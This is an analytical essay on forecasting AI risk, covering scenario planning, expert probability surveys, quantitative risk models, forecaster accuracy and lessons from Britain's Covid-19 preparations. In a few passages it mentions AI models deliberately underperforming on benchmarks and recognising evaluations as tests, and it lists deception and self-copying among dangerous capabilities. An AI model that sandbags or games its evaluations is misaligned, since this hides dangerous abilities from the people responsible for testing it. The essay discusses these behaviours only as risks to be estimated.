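Adding detail to a story can make it more persuasive without making it more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they had asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break in relations would follow. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together.

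An invasion and a break in relations can't be more likely together than a break alone, because every future with both includes a break. The participants, most of them professional analysts, found the break easier to imagine when the invasion gave them a reason for it.

Adding details quickly makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8^10). A reader who finds each detail reasonable may still feel fairly confident in the whole scenario.

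Most details in a good scenario aren't independent, which makes the whole scenario more likely than it would be if they were. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the next nine has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 50% chance. Writing period by period, as the AI Futures Project did, is a way to look for steps that follow from one another. But a scenario's writers are also the people most likely to overestimate how closely its steps are connected.

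A danger can be likely even if each story about it is improbable. OpenBrain's history almost certainly won't unfold exactly as written, but AI could come to automate AI research by a huge number of different routes, and their combined probability could be high. Debate about the danger should therefore focus on whether AI will automate AI research by any route, and use the story to explore what that might involve.

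### The dispute over probabilities

Like the Government Office for Science, CFG gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It considered doing so, but wanted readers to examine each future and the decisions leading to it. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts that the first planners at Shell, SRI and the consultancy Global Business Network insisted that nobody should attach probabilities to scenarios. Very few analysts have done so since, but Millett thinks the question is far from settled.

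One reason not to assign probabilities to scenarios is that this requires a complete list of outcomes that don't overlap. The British scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several or to move from one to another. There is also no sensible way to give odds for a future in which the British government does nothing about AI until 2030, which GO-Science itself calls implausible. Numbers also affect how people read scenarios, and many officials would stop reading "Take-Off" if they were told it had a 4% chance.

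Critics reply that planners can't avoid judging how likely each scenario is, so they will do it without saying so. Some will treat all five as equally likely, and others will plan for the one that suits them. For example, a department that has promised savings from AI has a reason to favor "Augmented Growth".

The weights given to scenarios can decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. A safeguard might cost £40 million and prevent a £500 million loss, but only in "Take-Off". With equal weights, that scenario gets 20%, so the safeguard has an expected benefit of £100 million and the department should buy it. At 2%, the expected benefit falls to £10 million and the department should not. Equal weighting also makes the results depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. Two of the five scenarios have slow progress, so slow progress gets 40%. Merging those two would reduce its weight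 to 25%, without any new evidence about AI.

The AI Futures Project's experience gives some support to both sides. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group estimates that AI did reach that speed-up. A minister who had relied on the forecast would have been badly misled. But the group could see how wrong its model had been only because it had given a number, and it changed its forecast within three months.

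The case against giving probabilities is strong for whole narratives but weaker for the trajectories behind them. The British scenarios rest on three trajectories, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These hardly overlap and cover most of the possibilities, so forecasters could give odds for each and later check their accuracy. The department with the £40 million safeguard doesn't need an exact figure. The safeguard pays for itself if "Take-Off" has more than an 8% chance, and people who disagree about the exact odds might still agree on whether they exceed 8%.

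### What the scenarios leave out

The choice of axes determines which differences between scenarios people notice. The British set has an axis for job losses because labour policy matters to British departments. CFG considered job losses but left them off its final list, treating them as a consequence of how capable AI becomes. It also left off a public backlash, a global economic crisis and the widespread belief that AI is conscious, because it judged that these matter mainly through their effects on other factors. That is a reasonable way to keep a list short, but a ministry that deals with protests or animal and machine welfare would probably have chosen differently.

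The Government Office for Science acknowledges several limits of its scenarios. None of the axes directly covers loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs. Shortages of energy and computing power could hold back the use of AI in many futures, and public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, though it accepts that laws, habits or high prices could prevent this. No scenario in the 2026 set has very capable AI that few people use. The 2023 set had one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The older set would be more useful to a hospital that invested heavily in AI and then found that patients refused to deal with it.

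Both sets leave out any new policy from the British government, because officials couldn't use a scenario that already contained a strict licensing law to test whether they need one. In 2023 this also led the team to avoid largely favourable futures, since the experts mostly thought that a good outcome would need government action. All five scenarios from that year therefore describe difficult futures, and the office added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 partly to restore the balance.

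The exclusion isn't complete, though. "Augmented Growth" depends on safety standards agreed between allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes countries. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario must include some action by its government. Officials who use this scenario to ask what Britain should do about AI safety therefore start from a world where Britain has already helped solve much of the problem.

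Some surprises lie on no axis. A war that has nothing to do with AI could cut off the supply of chips, or a scientific discovery could make today's models obsolete. The Government Office for Science suggests adding shocks to the scenarios to account for such surprises. Officials ask what would happen if a policy they rely on failed, if a trend they expect to continue stopped, or if something unexpected happened. In one of its examples, safety checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses. Adding shocks widens the range of futures considered, but the participants still have to think of them.

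A finding that holds in every scenario may also have weaker support than it seems to. The first theme the office lists as recurring across most or all of the five scenarios is the continued growth of AI capabilities. But the capability scale used to build the scenarios starts above the level of 2026, so no scenario could have contradicted this. The evidence for continued progress comes from the research behind the scale.

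### Testing a policy and planning backwards

Scenarios are well suited to finding weaknesses in a plan. In *stress-testing*, officials examine how a policy would fail in each scenario and look for changes that would help in several of them. A failure in one plausible scenario is enough to reveal a hidden assumption, even if officials can't say how likely that scenario is.

Suppose a health department wants to sign a five-year contract with one American company for an AI system that sorts hospital referrals, and to cut the staff who sort them now. The second column of the table applies each GO-Science scenario to that plan.

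| Scenario | What goes wrong with the contract |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The system still needs people to step in, and the department has let them go. |
| Open Frontier | Cheaper open-weight models appear, but the hospitals can't switch. Cyberattacks are frequent. |
| Augmented Growth | The system works well. Computing power is short, and staff can't cope when it fails. |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and the department has little power to bargain. |
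| Take-Off | The American government controls access to the best systems, and nobody can verify what they are aiming at. |

The plan's weak point is that it depends on a single system, which is risky for reasons that range from price to deception. The department could ask for a shorter contract with a right to change supplier, keep enough trained staff to sort urgent referrals by hand, and have them practise. These changes would cost money in every scenario and would bring the least benefit in "Augmented Growth". Deciding whether they are worth the money reopens the argument about probabilities, but the department now knows what it would be paying for.

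The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how well the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It therefore kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", extended them further into the future, and examined how each would affect patients, staff, care services and equality. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible.

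Assuming that AI will be capable seems sensible given how fast the technology has advanced. But it means the exercise can't reveal plans that would fail if AI turned out less capable than expected, such as training fewer radiologists because machines are expected to read the scans. If the machines couldn't do the work, the resulting shortage would take years to fix because specialists take years to train.

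In *backcasting*, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what the government controls from what it can only influence. The AI Futures Project has since written a long scenario that takes a similar approach, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

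The health department could set a smaller goal: by 2030, any hospital should be able to lose its AI systems for a week without cancelling urgent care. To be sure of that, it would need to run a national exercise in 2029. Each hospital would have to test its fallback arrangements in 2028, and contracts signed in 2027 would have to allow for them. The department could start now by finding out which services already depend on AI.

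## Can a probability be given to an AI harm that has never happened?

A health department can prepare for a week without its AI systems without estimating how likely that is, but it needs some idea of the probability to justify the cost. There are no past cases to count for a harm that has never happened, so any estimate has to rest on judgement. Researchers have asked experts to estimate the probability of whole catastrophes, and have also divided catastrophes into steps that seem easier to estimate. Such judgements can be partly checked against earlier predictions about AI, but most of those were about AI's capabilities rather than the harm it would cause.

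### What 272 experts estimated

In their Delphi study of June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. An expert who thought substantial harm most likely and catastrophe unlikely might put 10 points on "minor", 60 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". The researchers then averaged the experts' points. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something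 intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

The experts did this for two policy cases. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

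The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
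| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe. With mitigations, the estimate for AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, the entry closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

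The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so heavily that the order of the first four risks means little. They don't show how much the experts disagreed, and the disagreement was greatest over the probability of catastrophe.

### What the estimates imply together

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high probability from their results, because catastrophes are probably correlated. However, the separate estimates do limit what that probability could be.

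If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Using the higher published figures for the five risks in the table raises this to about 91%. If the risks instead overlapped so completely that every catastrophe was also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. It can't be lower, because 21.5% is the chance of the most likely risk alone.

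The 18 probabilities add up to at least 220%, so an average of at least 2.2 of the risks would become catastrophic by 2030, whether or not they are correlated. If the low figure were right and the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, about ten of the 18 risks would have to become catastrophic together, on average, whenever one did (2.2 ÷ 0.215).

Several entries in a risk assessment could describe the same event. Suppose terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 2 million people. An expert could count the deaths under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the developer had rushed the model out and regulators had missed the danger, the deaths could also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure. However, it is hard to see how they would also count under inequality, false information and environmental harm. The entries probably overlap in part, but the published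 data do little to show how much.

The combined figure may not reflect any single expert's view either. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. An expert who gave 15% to one risk might be surprised by the probability that 24 such answers imply together.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world economy's annual output. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They treat $100 billion as equivalent to 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while governments in rich countries usually value preventing a death at millions of dollars. The financial threshold is therefore much easier to reach.

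Steady losses could reach $100 billion without any dramatic event. One panellist wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI models under $20 billion a year with only pragmatic measures, and $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. The choice matters a great deal for crimes such as fraud, which were already common before AI.

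The study's published averages don't separate deaths from financial losses, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. Governments would prepare very differently for the two kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far higher threshold of about 800 million deaths.

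The panel may also have been unusually worried. Of 826 tracked invitations, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants came through a public form or professional networks. People who fear AI are probably more willing to spend hours on such a survey, and experts may choose a speciality because it alarms them. But the bias may not have the same direction for every risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, while specialists had ranked it only 20th for severity, so the specialists were less worried about it than the wider panel.

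The researchers describe the results as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so events given a 10% chance won't necessarily happen 10% of the time. Whether any catastrophe has occurred by late 2030 will be a weak test of the estimates. If none has, that would be surprising for a panel whose answers implied an 85% chance of one, but not for a panel whose answers implied 21.5%.

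### Breaking a harm into steps

When experts give one number for a whole catastrophe, nobody else can see which part of the story they find doubtful. Risk modellers try to make the parts visible. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt techniques from nuclear power and other industries to AI, and have tested them in depth on cybercrime. Their basic calculation is

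*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success*

Some risk models divide the number of attempted attacks into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They divide the chance of success into steps, such as gaining access to a network and installing malicious software there.

In an example with invented numbers, fifty criminal groups each attack four companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attacks, 10 successes and $20 million in damage a year. If AI doubles both the number of attacks each group makes and their chance of success, there are 400 attacks and 40 successes, and the damage quadruples to $80 million.

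The modellers first use past incidents and expert advice to estimate crime as it would be without AI. They then estimate how much AI changes each step, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Experts imagine a model that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and judge how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete the step. They give a best guess and a range, then discuss and revise their answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

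*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark score isn't enough without the other steps, because it measures a source of risk and not the harm that follows.

A model with explicit steps is also easier to correct. If it predicts ten times as much damage and the companies that track cybercrime see no change, the modellers know to look for a faulty step. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but it suggests that people know enough about cybercrime to recognise a bad estimate.

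It's doubtful that a reviewer could do the same for loss of control. The method usually starts from the record of a harm occurring without AI, and loss of control of AI has no such record. Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for loss of control because that harm can also be divided into steps, but they haven't tested this in depth. They don't claim it would work for slower harms such as disruption of the labour market.

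Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for a broad probability band, which can span a factor of ten, because there are no statistics to support a precise figure. Assessors choose the band by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. British officials use bands for a similar reason.

### How errors multiply

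Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also magnifies errors in them. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and experts can say only that each has a chance of between 0.3 and 0.7 once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The highest estimate for each step is only about 2.3 times the lowest, but the highest estimate for the catastrophe is about 69 times the lowest.

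That is the worst case. If the errors are unrelated, some probabilities will be higher than expected and others lower, and much of the error will cancel out. If each step's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a simulation would put the product between roughly 1% and 6% nine times out of ten. That range is still too wide for an insurer, but it might be narrow enough for a government deciding whether to buy a cheap precaution.

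An expert who overestimates how much AI helps criminals will probably overestimate it at every step. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the values in each run of the simulation from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. This doesn't help if all the experts share the same mistake. For example, a benchmark test may fail to reveal a model's full abilities, perhaps because the model deliberately does badly. Every estimate based on that test would then be too low, and the modellers expect that including this possibility would affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

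Each extra step lowers the estimated probability, just as extra details make a scenario less likely, so someone who wants a danger to look remote can keep adding steps. Assessors can guard against this by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. A group that has already broken into a bank's network and avoided detection for a month is probably skilled, so its chance of succeeding at the next step should be well above an average group's.

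Other routes may also lead to the same catastrophe. If the modelled route has a 3% chance and four independent, unmodelled routes have 3% each, the total chance is about 14%. To keep their first version simple, Murray and colleagues left out the usual allowance for unmodelled routes. People shown the car diagram similarly gave too little weight to causes they couldn't see. Murray and colleagues also accept that their method probably underestimates harms for which a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those separately.

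### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's notice of the 2023 results, the tournament brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants spent June to October making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

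Most of the experts and superforecasters didn't change their minds much, even after months in which each side could read the other's arguments. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Discussion evidently doesn't always bring estimates together when no event can show which estimate is right.

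Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
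| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more on every question. If the four questions were independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the two columns' products. But all four outcomes had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only somewhere between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

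Even strong evidence that forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve wouldn't settle the dispute about extinction, because they could still be right that people will keep it under control. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

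Forecasters' errors varied by technology. The same participants were much too optimistic about clean energy. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Multiplying every technology forecast by the same correction factor would therefore make some of them worse.

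More recent forecasts of AI show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This is a problem for risk modellers, whose methods are most advanced in cybercrime.

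In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months usually arrived within six to 18 months. Many readers dismissed Todd's March 2025 forecasts as company hype, but those for the end of 2026 also turned out to be too low.

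Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* described faster progress in 2025 than Lifland and Kokotajlo later measured. Overall, though, someone using forecasts made before 2026 should assume that AI's abilities will arrive sooner than the median forecast. The Delphi study's panel finished in November 2025, so if its experts also expected slower progress than followed, some of their estimates could be too low, even if their worries made other estimates too high.

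### Does every decision imply a probability?

People who follow Knight see a more basic problem than the poor record, which is that an unprecedented harm from AI belongs to no group of similar cases. They therefore think a figure of 10% expresses only a feeling, even though it looks like knowledge.

Andy Stirling, a British researcher in science policy, takes a similar view of expert advice. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), he distinguishes not knowing how likely an outcome is from not knowing what the possible outcomes are. He argues that advisers who give ministers a single answer hide both kinds of ignorance, and that they should instead present several answers with the assumptions behind each. A minister given a "10%" from the Delphi study, for example, couldn't tell whether the expert had in mind a million deaths or a steady loss of money.

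Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in, so a record of past cases is useful but not required. Their practical argument is that doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a measure costing governments $20 million a year was certain to prevent a $100 billion loss. Over five years it would cost $100 million, so it would be worth buying if the chance of the loss was above 0.1%. Governments that accepted those figures and rejected the measure on that basis would be acting as though the chance was lower, even if they never stated a probability.

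*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, argues that when a decision can't wait, "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials", meaning imprecise and contested expert judgements. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing an AI harm that has never happened, the engineers had no large set of trials to draw on.

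Stirling's side can reply that the implied figure may not reflect anybody's belief. Ministers may reject a measure because they have no money left or never understood the proposal. There is also good evidence that people don't treat all uncertainty as a single number. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or black.

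No single probability can explain both choices. Preferring to bet on red from the first urn implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. Preferring the first urn for a bet on black implies that black also has less than a 50% chance in the second, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Many Bayesians call this pair of choices a mistake, though Knight's followers can see it as sensible caution about an urn whose contents nobody knows.

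Much of the disagreement is about what a single figure leaves out. If a town has flooded in 5 of the last 50 years, its chance of flooding next year might be put at 10%, and an expert panel might give the same chance to an AI harm that has never happened. One more flood would raise the town's estimate only to about 12% (6 in 51), but one serious AI incident could move the panel from 10% to 40%. A Bayesian can express this difference by stating how much new evidence would change each estimate, but a minister who receives only "10%" doesn't learn it. Stirling is right that this omission is serious, but advisers can correct it and still give a figure.

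How accurate the estimate must be depends on what the precaution costs. The $20 million measure pays for itself if the chance of harm is above 0.1%. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance, so the measure would be worth buying even if the panel had overestimated a hundredfold. A measure costing $2 billion a year would need a chance above 10%, so buying it would be a mistake if the panel had overestimated by a little more than a factor of two. Rough estimates can therefore justify cheap precautions against AI much more easily than expensive ones, such as a long pause in development.

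Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the least acceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because they train a model on data and don't design its internal parts. They therefore have to rely more on probability estimates than a reactor designer does, with much less evidence.

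### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low estimates need special care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

*P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds almost nothing to this, so the real chance is about a thousand times the reported one.

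One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

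The test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to how courts should treat such fears, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. When the calculated probability is that low, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicist has misunderstood something.

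For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a model is very safe. Suppose the developer multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps and gets a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, in which case the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%. The formula then gives about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure.

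The formula changes high estimates much less. For example, an argument might give a 20% chance of catastrophe but have a 30% chance of being flawed. If the right figure would be 5% when the argument is flawed, the combined estimate falls to 15.5%. Allowing for error moves any estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument, and it raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative is higher.

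The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, 0.38%, is low enough that even a modest chance of error in their reasoning can change it substantially. Someone who sees an 80% chance that their figure is right and a 20% chance that the experts' 3% is right should estimate about 0.9%. That is more than double the superforecasters' figure but less than a third of the experts'.

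Ord and colleagues argue that crude values are enough to show when a very small number can't be trusted, in reply to the objection that the formula replaces one guess with three. They accept that nobody is likely to know accurately the chance that an argument is flawed, or the chance of catastrophe if it is. Safety claims can still be supported, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed.

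In the developer's case, adding a second test that also has a 5% chance of missing the danger would cut the chance of missing it altogether from 5% to 0.25%, and the risk from that source from one in 2,000 to one in 40,000. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If an outside evaluator uses the same benchmarks as the developer, and the model can recognise them as tests, the second result adds very little.

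## How well have risk lists and scenarios coped with new events?

Nobody can check most estimates of AI catastrophe yet, but records show how older risk lists and scenarios performed when something new happened. The fullest record concerns Covid-19, because the UK set up a public inquiry that could compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence. Its first report, on how well the country had prepared, came out in July 2024.

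### The pandemic Britain planned for

Influenza was the top civil emergency risk in British assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, quotes the briefing Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in July 2018. In it, officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case.

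The 3% chance covers any influenza pandemic, including a mild one, while 750,000 deaths is the toll of an extreme one. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is too high unless every pandemic is as bad as the worst case.

Officials had only two scenarios for infectious disease, and the gap between them was enormous.

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
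|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

They based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in 2002 and 2003. In 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. For influenza, they left out the effect of countermeasures because they judged it too hard to predict.

Covid-19 came from a coronavirus, like SARS, but spread like pandemic influenza. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines. That is about a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario and a thousand times the deaths in the other scenario.

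Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that the influenza scenario represented all pandemics well enough. A minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 applied in 2019, but it probably wasn't the reason, since a larger coronavirus outbreak would very probably have met it after SARS and the related disease MERS.

### How Covid-19 differed from the plan

The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those would die without effective treatment. For the 2020 population of 67 million, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

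They didn't expect to prevent many of those deaths, because they thought containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as they could, with basic precautions.

Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy was a poor plan for a virus that people could pass on without feeling ill. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, name asymptomatic transmission as the feature that British preparations failed to anticipate. Health officials need a great many tests to find carriers who feel well. The health service already tested, traced and isolated people for rare, dangerous infections, but nobody had prepared to do this for a whole country. Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

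In successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, officials wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

No one had properly assessed the side effects of trying to stop a pandemic, either. In 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, noting that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the assessment didn't cover links between risks well enough. Hallett also found that officials had paid too little attention to poverty and long-term ill health, which made many people more vulnerable to the virus and to the measures against it.

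### Was the list at fault, or the preparation?

Defenders of the register can point out that a pandemic was at the top of the list for about 15 years. On this view, officials identified the danger correctly, but the government failed to prepare for it.

Hancock's evidence gives this some support. He blamed a "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing one, and thought this was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. If he was right, adding a coronavirus scenario might only have produced a second plan for coping with mass deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

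The doctrine was also an old problem. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but less consistently to prevent them.

The list was right about the type of disaster, but its scenarios steered preparation away from a system that could trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people, which the country turned out to need. Ordinary contact tracing was enough in the small scenario, and planners thought containment was hopeless in the large one, so neither gave anyone a reason to build such a system.

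Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything. Her team relied on identifying useful capabilities and adapting them quickly, and it lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. Her point is fair for risk assessment in general, but one more scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would have covered most of the gap.

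Several departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event too far outside experience to foresee. Hallett rejected this because of the earlier SARS and MERS outbreaks. She accepted that experts across the Western world had considered influenza the greatest threat, and that it still is. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that an outbreak on the scale of SARS was likely, but that the committee couldn't suggest any estimate for a larger one. Such advice is hard to use in a system that requires a score for every scenario, and the department kept to the SARS-scale outbreak, which it could measure.

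Focusing on the worst case may also have slowed the response. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill testified that the government had concentrated on whether the worst case would occur and not enough on what was likely to happen.

The World Economic Forum's global ranking did worse than the British register at identifying the danger of a pandemic. Its January 2020 report ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of the ten most likely risks. Respondents had answered the survey in 2019, before the outbreak in Wuhan, so they could not have known about it. British officials had no news of the outbreak either, but they reached a much better answer by counting past pandemics.

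### What the government changed

Hallett recommended that officials stop relying on single worst cases, give more weight to prevention, and assess a wider range of scenarios and the links between them. The government had already added more general pandemic scenarios to its classified assessment in 2022. In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning shouldn't rely on one scenario and promised to give variations more prominence.

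The UK government still considers a single reasonable worst case the right benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. It also kept the system in which one department leads on each risk. Hallett wanted to abolish that system for emergencies that affect the whole country, but the Cabinet Office now shares leadership of those risks instead.

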